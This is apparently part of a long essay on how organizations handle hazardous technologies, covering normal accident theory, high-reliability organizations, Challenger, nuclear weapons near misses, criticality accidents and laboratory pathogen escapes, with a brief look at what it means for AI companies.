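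Engineers need fewer trials if they test safeguards separately. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if three safeguards fail together, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is 1 in a million, and about 300 clean trials of each safeguard are enough to support the 1 in 100 figures. But safeguards often share something, such as a power supply or maintenance staff. If a power cut disables all three once in every 10,000 uses, the true rate of catastrophe is about a hundred times higher than the calculated rate, and the 900 tests would have a better than 90% chance of including no power cut.

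## Why some organizations run hazardous systems safely

The sociologist Charles Perrow was interested in failures that combine in ways nobody foresees. His work on the subject began with a paper about the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and led to his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), as he recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012). He argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents even if everyone tries hard to prevent them. If he was right, competence can make such accidents rarer but can't rule them out. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley responded by studying organizations that had run dangerous technologies for years with very few serious accidents.

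### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the pumps that sent water to the plant's steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. The generators could no longer remove heat from the reactor, so it shut down automatically and the pressure in its cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, as it should have, but then stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed, so the operators didn't know that the reactor was losing its cooling water.

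The operators also had no gauge to show whether water still covered the radioactive core. The vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. They relied instead on the water level in a connected tank, which was high. To keep that tank from filling completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. Very little radiation escaped, and people in the area received an average dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

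The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, according to *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his theory. Three had happened before, and the other was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but when all four interacted, the operators followed their training and made things worse. More than half the core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not had a fresh insight.

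Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage is complex in this sense. An assembly line is simpler, because a fault in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Tight coupling means there is little slack. Steps have to follow a fixed order without delay, and substitutes are hard to find, so a failure can spread before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can wait a week.

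Some of Perrow's examples show how he combined the two properties:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

A normal accident happens in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called it normal because it is inevitable in such a system, even though it may be very rare.

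These properties require conflicting kinds of management. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because people have to respond quickly and in a set way. If the system is also complex, its operators need the freedom to act on their own judgment, because they may be the only ones who can work out what is happening. Perrow doubted that an organization could provide both. He wanted society to abandon, scale back or redesign such systems if an accident could kill hundreds of people at once.

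He also had an explanation for why catastrophes are so rare. A release of poison gas kills thousands only if several other things go wrong too, such as the wind blowing it towards a crowded town with no warning. This happened at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly in the same conditions. A chemical company may therefore have no deaths on its record only because it has been lucky.

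### The Berkeley group's reply

The political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin started the Berkeley project in 1984, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. They studied air traffic control, US Navy aircraft carriers and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

The aircraft carriers had the hardest conditions. An officer told the researchers to picture San Francisco's airport with one short, rocking runway, slippery with salt water and oil, where planes land and take off at the same time among live bombs. Many of the crew were about 20 years old. Almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months, and half the officers left each year. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts came to think that this turnover made the ships safer (*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*,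 1987). All but the most junior people were teaching one job while learning another, so they kept questioning procedures that a settled crew might have taken for granted. Long-serving petty officers carried their knowledge from ship to ship.

This worked only with enough practice. The Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish learning during a difficult exercise. They succeeded, but the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher.

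Carrier crews also had a way to handle Perrow's dilemma about control. On paper, the carriers were strict hierarchies, but crews ran flight operations much more informally. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights if something looked dangerous, and faced no penalty for a false alarm. Shared training and rules provided the central control, and individuals could still act without waiting for orders.

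Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this authority is easier to give on a carrier than in most places. A sailor can only call off a landing, which is almost always safe in open sea with little traffic. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come too close to a plane taking off from another runway, and this has caused near misses. Letting anyone stop the work makes most sense when stopping is safe and causes little loss.

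In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarized what high-reliability organizations have in common as five habits, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes roughly as follows:

- They look for small failures and study near misses. If nothing has gone wrong lately, they worry that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They distrust simple explanations, and they hire people with different backgrounds who will interpret the same event differently.
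- They always have a few people watching what the system is actually doing.
- They practice responding to surprises, including with teams put together on the spot.
- They let the people who know most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank.

Flight Safety Australia gives an everyday example of the first habit. Engineers found circuit breakers of the wrong strength in some Saab airliners. Instead of just replacing them, they asked what the worst result might be. It was an overheated wire and a fire on board, and the manufacturer published a warning.

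### Why naval flying became safer

The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to the same magazine. These counts cover all naval aircraft and are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew. Less flying may explain part of the fall but not all of it, since the Navy would have had to fly less than a hundredth as much.

New equipment probably explains more. After the Second World War, the Navy replaced propeller planes with jets, whose engines Perrow considered less complex in his sense. It also replaced straight decks with angled ones, which let a pilot who misses the arresting wires take off again instead of hitting the planes parked ahead. New landing lights showed pilots whether they were on the right path, and radar let controllers on the ship guide them in.

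Rochlin and colleagues stress that crews had to learn to use all this at sea, because no manual explained how to fit it into their existing routines. Organization therefore probably contributed to the improvement too, but totals for two years so far apart can't show how much. The Navy learned to handle its new machines partly from its crashes, and the heavy losses of 1954 suggest that it was not highly reliable at first.

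### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records of how the US military handled nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory because the military had strict discipline and many backups, and there had never been an accidental nuclear war.

Sagan looked at how the organizations behaved, because Perrow and the Berkeley group both expected catastrophes to be rare, so counting them couldn't settle the question. If the Berkeley group was right, the records should show leaders who put safety first, backups that caught mistakes, and units that learned from their errors. If Perrow was right, they should show close calls nobody had planned for, backups that created new dangers, and officers who covered up mistakes or drew the wrong lessons from them.

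Sagan found many close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where the Air Force put nuclear warheads on test missiles during the crisis. One Atlas missile there was already waiting for a test launch, and the Air Force still fired it, without a warhead, across the Pacific. Soviet observers who knew about the other missiles could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

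In the same week, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

A crash in January 1968 is a better example of a backup creating a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near Thule, Greenland, partly to check whether the early-warning radar there was still intact if communications with it failed. A bomber on this duty crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had caused a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

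The records also show that safety did not always come first. According to an official history from 1986, which the National Security Archive has published, the military couldn't claim to do everything possible for safety because it wanted to keep its weapons assembled and ready for use.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. Perrow agreed, and welcomed Sagan's point that rivalry between military organizations had kept them from learning from accidents. But Leveson and colleagues note that the same near misses could be evidence of a robust system, since something always stopped them from becoming disasters. For example, the officer on the runway could have been there by luck, or could have been the kind of person the Berkeley group described.

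Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's research on nuclear accidents, reports that at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. None caused a full nuclear explosion, and Blair gives part of the credit to the engineers and crews who handled the weapons. But by the 3/n rule, 32 serious accidents without an explosion show only that the chance of an explosion in each accident was probably below about 9%. Sagan has strong evidence that the organizations often failed to work as the Berkeley group would expect, but much weaker evidence about how close they came to nuclear war, because nobody knows what the Soviet or American leaders would have done next.

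### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to see a breach of safety norms as normal after it repeatedly does no harm. She developed it in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After several early flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded some of the rings, though the design allowed for no erosion. But the shuttles kept coming home safely, so NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, began to treat a certain amount as acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster, found that officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the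 erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman objected that a safety factor is a margin in something that is working properly, and that a beam meant to carry a load without cracking has already failed if it cracks a third of the way through.

Vaughan found that the people involved mostly followed the rules, which is more worrying than if they had been reckless. Each decision to accept a little more damage went through the normal reviews and was consistent with the one before, so it would not have looked outrageous to someone who had approved that one.

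The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay because the forecast was far colder than on any earlier flight, and they feared the rubber O-rings would be too stiff to seal. NASA managers challenged them. Contractors normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, later told the Rogers Commission that this time the company had felt it had to prove the shuttle was not ready. The engineers had data from only a few cold flights and couldn't prove it, so Thiokol's managers overruled them. This shift in the burden of proof matters most when a technology is new, because there is too little evidence to prove either safety or danger, so whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose.

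Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, which made the decision to launch easier because managers were confident that the shuttle would survive if the first ring failed. But the cold affected both rings, and Leveson and colleagues describe how the failure of the first led to the failure of the second.

Feynman also reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100, according to *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer. The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been less than one in a million. With the engineers' figure, it would have been about 39%. The disaster may have made some of the engineers more pessimistic by the time Feynman wrote, but even a much lower estimate from them would have been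 closer to the actual loss rate than the official one.

The 24 safe flights before Challenger did little to test these estimates, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there was about a 79% chance that all 24 would be safe. But people who judged safety by results would probably have become more confident even as the O-rings kept eroding.

NASA redesigned the boosters, but similar habits returned. Before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, employees had a screensaver counting down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. Managers treated the damage that would destroy Columbia as a routine maintenance problem.

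Vaughan's idea could reconcile Perrow with the Berkeley group. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a proposal by Shrivastava and colleagues that the two theories apply at different times in an organization's life. A reliable organization starts with good procedures, but a good record makes people complacent, and they gradually depart from the procedures to save effort. This does no harm until an unusual event requires everyone to work closely together, which they no longer know how to do. The proposal is plausible, but it could explain almost any outcome.

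### Whether reliability can be taught

The US Navy's submarine program is good evidence that an organization can become safer on purpose. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a strict system for certifying that submarines are watertight and can recover from flooding. It has not lost a certified submarine since. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified, because the Navy was in a hurry to send it back to sea. Nobody knows for certain why it sank, so certification might not have saved it. SUBSAFE is weaker evidence for the five habits in particular, because it improved parts and inspections as well as attitudes.

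Hospitals made the most deliberate attempt to copy high-reliability organizations, with some programs starting around 2007. Raymond Arnold (2022), in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, looked for results and found a report of one striking success. Over nine years, a group of organizational changes was reportedly followed by a drop to zero in "serious safety events" (departures from the standard of care that cause a patient more than minor or brief harm), though Arnold found the zero hard to believe.

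The figure is open to doubt because it is a before-and-after count, so anything else that improved over nine years could have contributed. It also depends on which unusual events staff reported, which reports risk specialists chose to investigate, and how events were classified. Doctors had no formal training in reporting and mostly told nurses about their concerns. The count would fall if care became safer, but also if people reported less or reviewers became more lenient about what met the standard. A convincing test would compare hospitals that adopted the program with similar ones that did not, using outcomes, such as deaths, that nobody can reclassify.

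Hospitals also can't cancel risky treatments as easily as an aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights, so telling them to put safety first doesn't settle what they should do. Roberts (2018) argued that research and practice had diverged as health care rushed to adopt these ideas. She expected reliable networks of hospitals to work very differently from the organizations in the original studies.

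Arnold was interested in companies developing AI, so his main question was whether any of this would help researchers, and he doubted it. Nuclear plants, aircraft carriers, air traffic control and hospitals all do roughly the same things repeatedly, and they usually find out about a mistake soon. Researchers often do something for the first time and may not learn for years that it was dangerous. Arnold thought some habits would still be useful to them, such as tracking failures and resisting simple explanations. But a focus on the present suits a flight deck crew better than people choosing a direction for research. Even deferring to experts could backfire, because the person who knows most about making an invention work may not be the best judge of how it could go wrong.

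Arnold acknowledged that these were rough notes after about ten hours of reading, but Leveson and colleagues had already made a similar case in more detail. La Porte himself wrote that people in high-reliability organizations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, and that their technology is fairly stable. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years. Carriers improved slowly, and safety was nearly the whole purpose of the peacetime operations the researchers observed. A research laboratory, by contrast, tries to find out what nobody knows, often in competition with others. Arnold suggested that designing new naval aircraft or doing dangerous biological research would be a closer comparison, but he had not found studies of how people manage either safely.

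### Cases chosen by their outcome

The Berkeley researchers picked organizations with good safety records, then looked for common features. This method can't show that those features made the organizations safe. If 80% of all organizations encourage staff to report errors, about 80% of the safest ones will too, even if reporting has no effect. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, acknowledges that most research in the field still uses cases chosen this way. Amalberti and colleagues' five barriers have the same weakness.

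Perrow criticized accident investigators for the reverse mistake of blaming the conditions they find at a plant after an accident, without checking other plants where the same conditions did no harm. But in a footnote to *Normal Accidents*, he conceded that he might have made a similar mistake by judging how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make his theory circular.

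Even so, Perrow's classification fits the safety record badly. He put aircraft in the most dangerous group and mining lower, but airlines are extremely safe and mining has been very dangerous. Leveson and colleagues think he was wrong to classify whole industries, because complexity and coupling depend on how engineers design a particular system. Air traffic controllers keep planes far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, so they have time to correct a mistake before it spreads. On this view, air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, and the Berkeley group was wrong to use it as a counterexample to Perrow.

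Leveson and colleagues also argue that both sides pay too much attention to things that break. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although its parts worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief, normal signal when they unfolded. The software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. More reliable legs or software would not have helped, because the mistake was in how the designers had fitted them together.

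It is also hard to say what would prove either theory wrong. In 1984 Perrow expected a major nuclear accident within a decade, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded two years later. But he didn't count Chernobyl, Bhopal, Challenger or the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns as normal accidents, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Investigators can find such mistakes after almost any disaster, so very few would qualify. If a complex, tightly coupled system has no accidents, a defender of Perrow's theory can say it hasn't run long enough.

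Defenders of high reliability theory can similarly excuse an accident by saying that the organization had stopped being highly reliable beforehand. Pacific Gas and Electric is a difficult case for them. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. The Berkeley researchers had studied other parts of the company, so the explosion doesn't refute their findings, but it shows that a safe nuclear plant is weak evidence that its owner's other operations are safe.

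Researchers could test both theories better by scoring organizations first and then seeing which ones have accidents. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that the five habits would allow this, since an outsider can look for them before anything goes wrong. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker measured complexity and coupling at chemical plants and refineries, and Perrow reports that the results supported his theory, though he is not a neutral judge. Comparing plants with similar hazards is a much fairer test than comparing a reactor with a university.

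## How skilled scientists handled nuclear and biological dangers

Most of the organizations that the Berkeley group studied did familiar work with stable technology. Nuclear physicists in the 1940s and molecular biologists in the 1970s, by contrast, were doing dangerous things for the first time. They included some of the best researchers in the world, so if research competence leads to safe handling, they should have good safety records.

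### The atmospheric ignition calculation

In 1942, while physicists were planning the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as later saying it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this.

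The physicists answered the question by comparing two rates. Very hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse. It loses energy when its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. The ratio of the two is a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss by radiation / rate of energy gain from fusion

If this is above 1 at every temperature, the air always cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

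Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so when Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in August 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602, they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed that nuclei fused whenever they touched and that all the energy stayed in the air nearby. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1, falling to about 1.6 at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters. In such a large fireball, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would stop the reaction. The three physicists also concluded that hydrogen in steam rising from the ocean could not keep the reaction going.

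Because the assumptions were so pessimistic, the real margin was much larger than 1.6. But it covered only the reactions and processes the physicists had thought of. They acknowledged a remote possibility of some more complicated kind of burning, and recommended further work because of the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations."

The report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere is dated a year after the first nuclear test in July 1945, so it is hard to say how well anyone checked the calculation beforehand. *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions on how well leaders will handle AI, quotes Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, who thought the physicists had dismissed the question without much double-checking. Some readers replied that the wartime calculations had satisfied the physicists involved, who may have put off the formal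 report until after the war. Both could be true, since wartime secrecy left few outsiders who could have looked for a mistake. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, James Conant, a senior official who watched the test, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

The physicists were right. In 1979, two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory published a fuller analysis and concluded that no explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. But being right doesn't show that the checking was good enough for the stakes. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later pointed out that the risk of a disaster depends on whether the argument for safety is itself sound:

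P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations has a serious flaw, and the risk is 1% in those cases. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly reduce that chance, but having a second team repeat it separately might.

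### Castle Bravo

Nine years after the first nuclear test, physicists at Los Alamos did overlook an important reaction. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers had predicted that the test, called Castle Bravo, would produce 6 to 7 megatons (the force of 6 to 7 million tons of TNT), but it produced 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

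The fuel combined deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 turns into tritium when a neutron hits it, and that tritium fuses very readily with deuterium. They expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron breaks it up too:

lithium-7 + fast neutron → tritium + helium-4 + slower neutron

This produced extra tritium to burn and left a neutron free to cause more reactions.

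The physicists failed to predict the yield because they didn't know which nuclear reactions matter at temperatures nobody had tested, the same kind of problem they had faced with the ignition question. For the atmosphere they had calculated a worst case, but for the bomb they made a best estimate. If they had also calculated the yield with all the lithium acting as fuel, they would have had some warning. Their estimates could also be too high, as when a bomb from the Livermore laboratory, tested later in the same series, produced only about a tenth of its expected yield.

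Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. Failures of procedure also contributed to the harm. Officials had not evacuated the nearby atoll of Rongelap before the test, went ahead although the wind forecast had worsened overnight, and took about two days to move the islanders out. A smaller bomb would still have produced dangerous fallout. The government then made matters worse through secrecy. It announced that the exposed people were well and later withheld details of the fallout from Japanese doctors. According to the National Security Archive, the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighboring Ailinginae.

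After Bravo, the physicists corrected their mistake about lithium within weeks, and the test organizers revised their predictions and greatly enlarged the area closed to ships. But it took nine years and considerable outside pressure to end the atmospheric testing that had spread the fallout. Public anger contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

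### Deaths at Los Alamos

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. It usually produces a burst of radiation rather than a large explosion, so it mostly endangers people nearby. Two such accidents killed Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, who had both helped assemble the plutonium core for the first nuclear test, according to *Criticality and Radiation Accidents*.

On August 21, 1945, Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the plutonium, and he wanted to know how many would bring the core close to a chain reaction. His instruments showed that the last brick would be too much. As he drew it back, it slipped onto the pile. He pushed it off and took the pile apart, but he died 28 days later.

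Nine months later, Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core. He was lowering a beryllium shell over it, with only the tip of a screwdriver holding the last gap open, when the shell dropped. He died nine days later, and the seven other people in the room received significant doses of radiation.

Both men understood the danger, because it was exactly what they were measuring. The procedure was at fault because it depended on nobody's hand ever slipping. The laboratory's leaders also let work by hand continue after the first death. After the second, they stopped it and moved these experiments to a site where the operators worked by remote control from a quarter of a mile away. Researchers at Los Alamos had eight more accidental chain reactions by the end of 1962, but they had made most such mistakes much less dangerous, and none of the eight killed anyone.

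The laboratory's chemical plant relied on safety practices instead of distance or shielding. In December 1958, a tank of plutonium solution there underwent a chain reaction that killed the tank's operator.

### Criticality accidents in laboratories and factories

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000, Los Alamos report LA-13638) describes 60 criticality accidents around the world, excluding those at large power reactors. Thirty-eight happened in experiments or research reactors, where the staff were usually experts in the physics of chain reactions. The other 22 happened in plants that processed nuclear material, where the operators usually lacked that expertise. The research accidents killed 12 people and the plant accidents killed nine.

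These totals can't show which group was safer, because nobody has counted the hours each group worked. Researchers also bring material close to a chain reaction on purpose, while plant operators try to stay well away from one. Still, the totals show that expertise was not enough to prevent accidents. In 1997, more than fifty years after Daghlian's death, an experienced researcher at the Russian weapons center in Sarov broke the rules by working alone and died after assembling uranium and copper by hand.

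McLaughlin and colleagues found no plant accident that resulted from a specialist's faulty calculation or involved unknown physics. Equipment failure was never the sole cause. The accidents came from poor design, management and operation, usually in combination. In one common pattern, workers poured a solution into a wide tank that could hold enough uranium or plutonium for a chain reaction, without knowing how much was already in it.

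Incentives were part of the problem, because Cold War governments wanted high production. An accident at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, shows how far someone might go to correct a mistake. In December 1968, a shift supervisor found more plutonium in a tank than the rules allowed. He had operators draw off some of the solution with improvised equipment and pour it into an unsuitable vessel, which started a chain reaction. After the evacuation, he tricked the radiation supervisor into leaving and went back in, apparently to empty the vessel. This caused another chain reaction, and he died about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues blame at least one fatal accident on a supervisor's eagerness to fix a problem before management found out, and they recommend rules that encourage people to report their own mistakes.

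Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one accidental nuclear chain reaction a year in their plants. After the mid-1960s, the rate fell to about one every ten years. Companies and governments hired specialists in criticality safety and replaced wide tanks with narrow ones, from which too many neutrons escape to sustain a chain reaction. The last such accident in the United States was in 1978, and the last reported anywhere was in 1999, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020).

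Expertise contributed a great deal to this improvement. Some of the researchers who ran chain-reaction experiments realized that plant workers faced the same danger with less understanding of it. On their own initiative, they worked with plant experts on written guidance, beginning with a safety guide in 1957, and many later helped write national and international standards. Experts also helped in emergencies. In 1965, a chain reaction in a tank at Mayak produced 11 bursts in one night. Staff measured the radiation from a safe place until they understood the timing of the bursts. Then a senior engineer went in for about 20 seconds and dropped a ball of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the tank. The reaction stopped, and nobody received a dangerous dose.

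### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The monkey virus could cause tumors in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

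In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume the work. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones.

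Besides sealed rooms and special cabinets, they recommended a new precaution, using bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A spill would then do less harm, much as distance had limited the harm from mistakes at Los Alamos. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into rules with four levels of physical containment. It also required each institution to set up a safety committee. The rules applied only to research with NIH funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

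Asilomar is the best example here of the restraint that Carlsmith distinguishes from technical ability. The scientists stopped before anyone was hurt, because of a danger that was only hypothetical. It is weaker evidence that they could have contained a serious danger, because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than they had feared. When researchers gave mice bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumor virus, they found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979.

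The incentives to comply were also unusually strong. The full pause lasted only seven months. Few laboratories could do the experiments, no industry yet depended on them, and most of the scientists relied on a handful of government funders. Many also feared that politicians would impose stricter rules if they did nothing. Compliance became less reliable once scientists had more to gain from the experiments. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the gene for insulin used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again with an approved one.

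The organizers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but it left out the people with the strongest reasons to make dangerous organisms on purpose.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the cause would have revealed a violation. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records.

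Two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples, which later showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. In 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and a team led by American biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometers away. Meselson had earlier thought the story about meat plausible, so the cover-up had misled at least one leading expert outside the Soviet Union.

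The immediate cause was probably a procedural failure. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons program, wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and that the next shift started the machinery without knowing it was missing. He was not there, so his account is secondhand. Secrecy did further harm because doctors did not know at first what they were treating and other laboratories could not learn from the accident. According to Alibek, the government's main response was to move production to Kazakhstan. The program continued, which suggests its leaders saw the accident mainly as a threat to its secrecy.

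### The SARS escapes

SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, killed about 800 people before health authorities stopped the outbreak in July 2003. The virus then escaped from laboratories in three places within nine months. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) gives the numbers of people exposed and infected. The laboratories' biosafety levels, on a scale of 1 to 4, come from *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*.

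| Laboratory | Biosafety level | Exposed | Infected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, August 2003 | 3 | 84 | 1 | A student handled samples of another virus that SARS had contaminated |
| Taiwan, December 2003 | 4 | 74 | 1 | A researcher cleaned up a spill without full protection |
| Beijing, April 2004 | 3 | 747 | 11 | Staff moved virus that they wrongly thought was dead to an ordinary laboratory |

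Blacksell and colleagues attribute all three escapes to procedural errors. The laboratories had expensive equipment and trained virologists, and the Taiwanese one had the highest containment level. The Beijing outbreak spread beyond the laboratory and killed the mother of an infected researcher.

Nobody in Beijing had properly confirmed that the method for killing the virus worked, so there was a gap in knowledge there too. Similar mistakes happened at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014 and at the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground, whose staff shipped live anthrax they believed was dead. Sending a sample to a safer-looking room feels like it reduces risk, so people may check less carefully when a mistake matters most.

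All three governments temporarily closed the laboratories involved. Singapore brought in foreign experts to review its laboratories and passed a law on dangerous germs and toxins in 2005. In China, the head of the national disease control center resigned. Health authorities had recent practice from the main outbreak and traced contacts quickly, which is probably one reason none of the escapes started another outbreak.

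### Counting laboratory infections

In the newest systematic review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (2025), Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues found 250 reports of 712 people infected in laboratories between 2000 and 2024. Research laboratories had 276 infections and eight deaths, while clinical laboratories, which mostly test patients' samples, had 227 and five. Needle injuries and poor use of protective equipment were major risks in both. Nobody knows how many people did each kind of work or how many infections went unreported, so we cannot conclude from these counts that researchers are more careless than clinical staff.

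A few large incidents can also dominate such counts. In the 2023 review by Blacksell and colleagues, 154 of 309 infections came from one kind of *Salmonella*, including 109 in a single American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% of infections to procedural errors, and they also listed 16 escapes of germs from laboratories or vaccine plants. By far the most harmful escape was in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, where a vaccine factory used expired disinfectant and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease usually caught from livestock. Like the later criticality accident at Los Alamos, it happened in routine production rather than in advanced research.

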